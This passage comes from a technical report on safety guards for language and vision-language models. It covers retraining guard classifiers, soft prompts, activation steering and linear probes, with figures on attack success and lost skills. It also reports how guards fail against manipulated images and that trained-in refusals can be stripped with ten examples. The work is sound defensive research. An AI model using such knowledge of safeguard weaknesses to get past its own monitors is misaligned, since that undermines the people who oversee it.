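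The result probably differs from Hossain and colleagues' because of the data. The 1,000 cases included the original prompts and answers, which came from some of the same datasets as the older tests, so the guard kept training on its old task while it learned the new one. This technique, called replay, worked here with a small dataset.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar stability in a commercial guard from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Each time a new threat appears, the company generates about 4,000 examples, keeps the half or so that are hardest for the current guard plus some easy ones, and adds them to the examples kept from earlier rounds. It then trains a new 1.7-billion-parameter guard from the original base model, so damage to one guard's weights doesn't carry over to the next. Over six rounds, the average F1 on six general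 safety tests rose slightly, from 85.3 to 86.8, and scores on threats from earlier rounds stayed high.

Updating the guard takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's old manual process. The updates are necessary because the original guard wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests phrased as role play. Retraining the guard cut that to 1.7%. The 1% in the worked example could therefore be far too optimistic for kinds of request that a guard's training didn't cover. The automated process handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The one failure was an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language. Danish developers copying the method would need to check their generated examples carefully.

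A guard can also lose earlier abilities when it is trained on new data, but its developers can prevent this more easily than developers of a specialised component can. A guard is small and has one task, and its old and new training data are of the same kind, so retraining it on all of the data is practical. Developers of a specialised component often lack the original data or the resources to repeat the training.

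### Prompts, soft prompts and steering

Some methods leave the weights unchanged but alter what the model does while it runs. The simplest is a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, which nearly eliminated harmful answers in Roh and colleagues' audio models. It was less effective in *SafetyReminder*, where Tang, Xin and colleagues compared several such methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B and a safety prompt lowered average attack success only from 76.1% to 60.8%. The prompt helped a lot against one set of plain harmful requests but did almost nothing against images that attackers had altered to manipulate the model.

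Tang and colleagues' own method learns a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that enter the model like words but don't correspond to any real words. Training adjusts only these vectors. They used four, which for this model makes 16,384 numbers, fewer than a rank-8 LoRA uses for one large matrix.

1. Train a small classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity, using 512 text prompts.
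2. Train the soft prompt on another 512 examples, each with a partly written answer. After a harmful beginning, the model should break off and refuse. After a harmless one, it should carry on as if nothing had happened.
3. When the model is in use, add the soft prompt after every 16 tokens and run the classifier. If the score is above 0.8, leave the soft prompt in place. Otherwise remove it and let the model continue.

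The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's results as percentages. The last three columns come from MM-Vet, a test of image skills. ASTRA is a form of activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity. BlueSuffix cleans up the image and text and adds a safety message before the model receives them.

| Method | Attack success | Image skills | Mathematics part | Questions refused |
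|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 27.9 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Written safety prompt | 60.8 | 27.6 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| BlueSuffix | 42.5 | 15.6 | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| ASTRA | 13.3 | 27.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Soft prompt | 5.0 | 28.0 | 7.7 | 3.7 |

The soft prompt did best by a wide margin. It also worked on Qwen2-VL-7B, where attack success fell from 50.0% to 4.7% and skill hardly changed. MM-Vet consists of ordinary questions, though, so these results don't show how often the model would refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

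An external guard can weaken a skill even though the model's weights stay frozen. BlueSuffix cut LLaVA's score for image skills almost in half. ASTRA left LLaVA's average stable but wiped out its mathematics score. LLaVA could already barely do the mathematics, so Qwen2-VL is better evidence. With ASTRA, its mathematics score fell from 49.2 to 30.4 while its overall score rose. As with retraining, a stable average can hide the loss of a narrow skill.

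*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested steering on models specialised for code, mathematics and medicine. Its method, CREST, lets the specialised model write up to 15 tokens and checks whether its internal activity looks harmful. If it does, CREST takes a safety direction from a general chat model, translates it into the specialised model's internal coordinates, and adds it for the next 50 tokens. Insecure code fell from 18% to 14% of answers. Safe responses rose from 92% to 96% for the mathematics model and stayed at 99% for the medical model. Answers took 1.3 times as long to generate.

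Skill scores changed by at most one percentage point, but the coding test may not be sensitive enough to show damage. The coding model solved only about 23% of HumanEval without steering. A general Qwen model of the same size and generation scored 81% in Mou and colleagues' experiments, so something in the set-up probably lowered the score.

Letting another model influence each token is riskier. When Gan and colleagues used a general Qwen model to guide the mathematics model this way, accuracy on school problems fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. In 85% of the wrong answers, the correct result appeared in the text, but the general model had kept the mathematics model from stopping, and the scoring software picked up a later number. Three other guide models lowered accuracy by only about 3 points each, and nothing obvious predicted which guide would cause a large drop.

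### When to train safety into the model

A guard works only when people reach the model through it, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one. Developers who publish their weights therefore have a strong reason to train refusals into the model. Someone determined can remove those refusals, and Zheng and colleagues did so with only ten training examples. But most people run a model as they find it, so the refusals still apply when they use it.

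Some harms also depend on context that only the main model can interpret. A guard could receive the same recording, picture and conversation but interpret them less accurately, especially when the task requires an unusual skill. For example, if the Danish recogniser is the only available model that can handle a regional accent, an outside guard can't reliably judge what those speakers say.

A probe is a compromise. It is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, and Cunningham and colleagues use one as the cheap first check in their guard. In its basic form it computes

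probability of harm = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the vector of internal activity at one token, w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic function. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score inside the brackets over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't set off the alarm. The vectors in the Danish recogniser's backbone have 2,048 entries, so a probe on one layer would have only 2,049 numbers to learn. It would use whatever the recogniser has understood, accent included, and reading the activity wouldn't change the transcripts.

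The developers would have to retrain the probe whenever they changed the recogniser. They would also have to check that the recogniser still represents harm clearly enough for the probe to detect, since fine-tuning on speech weakened the refusal signal in Roh and colleagues' audio models. If a probe trained on Danish speech can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the developers will need to add a separate guard that understands Danish or give the recogniser safety training.
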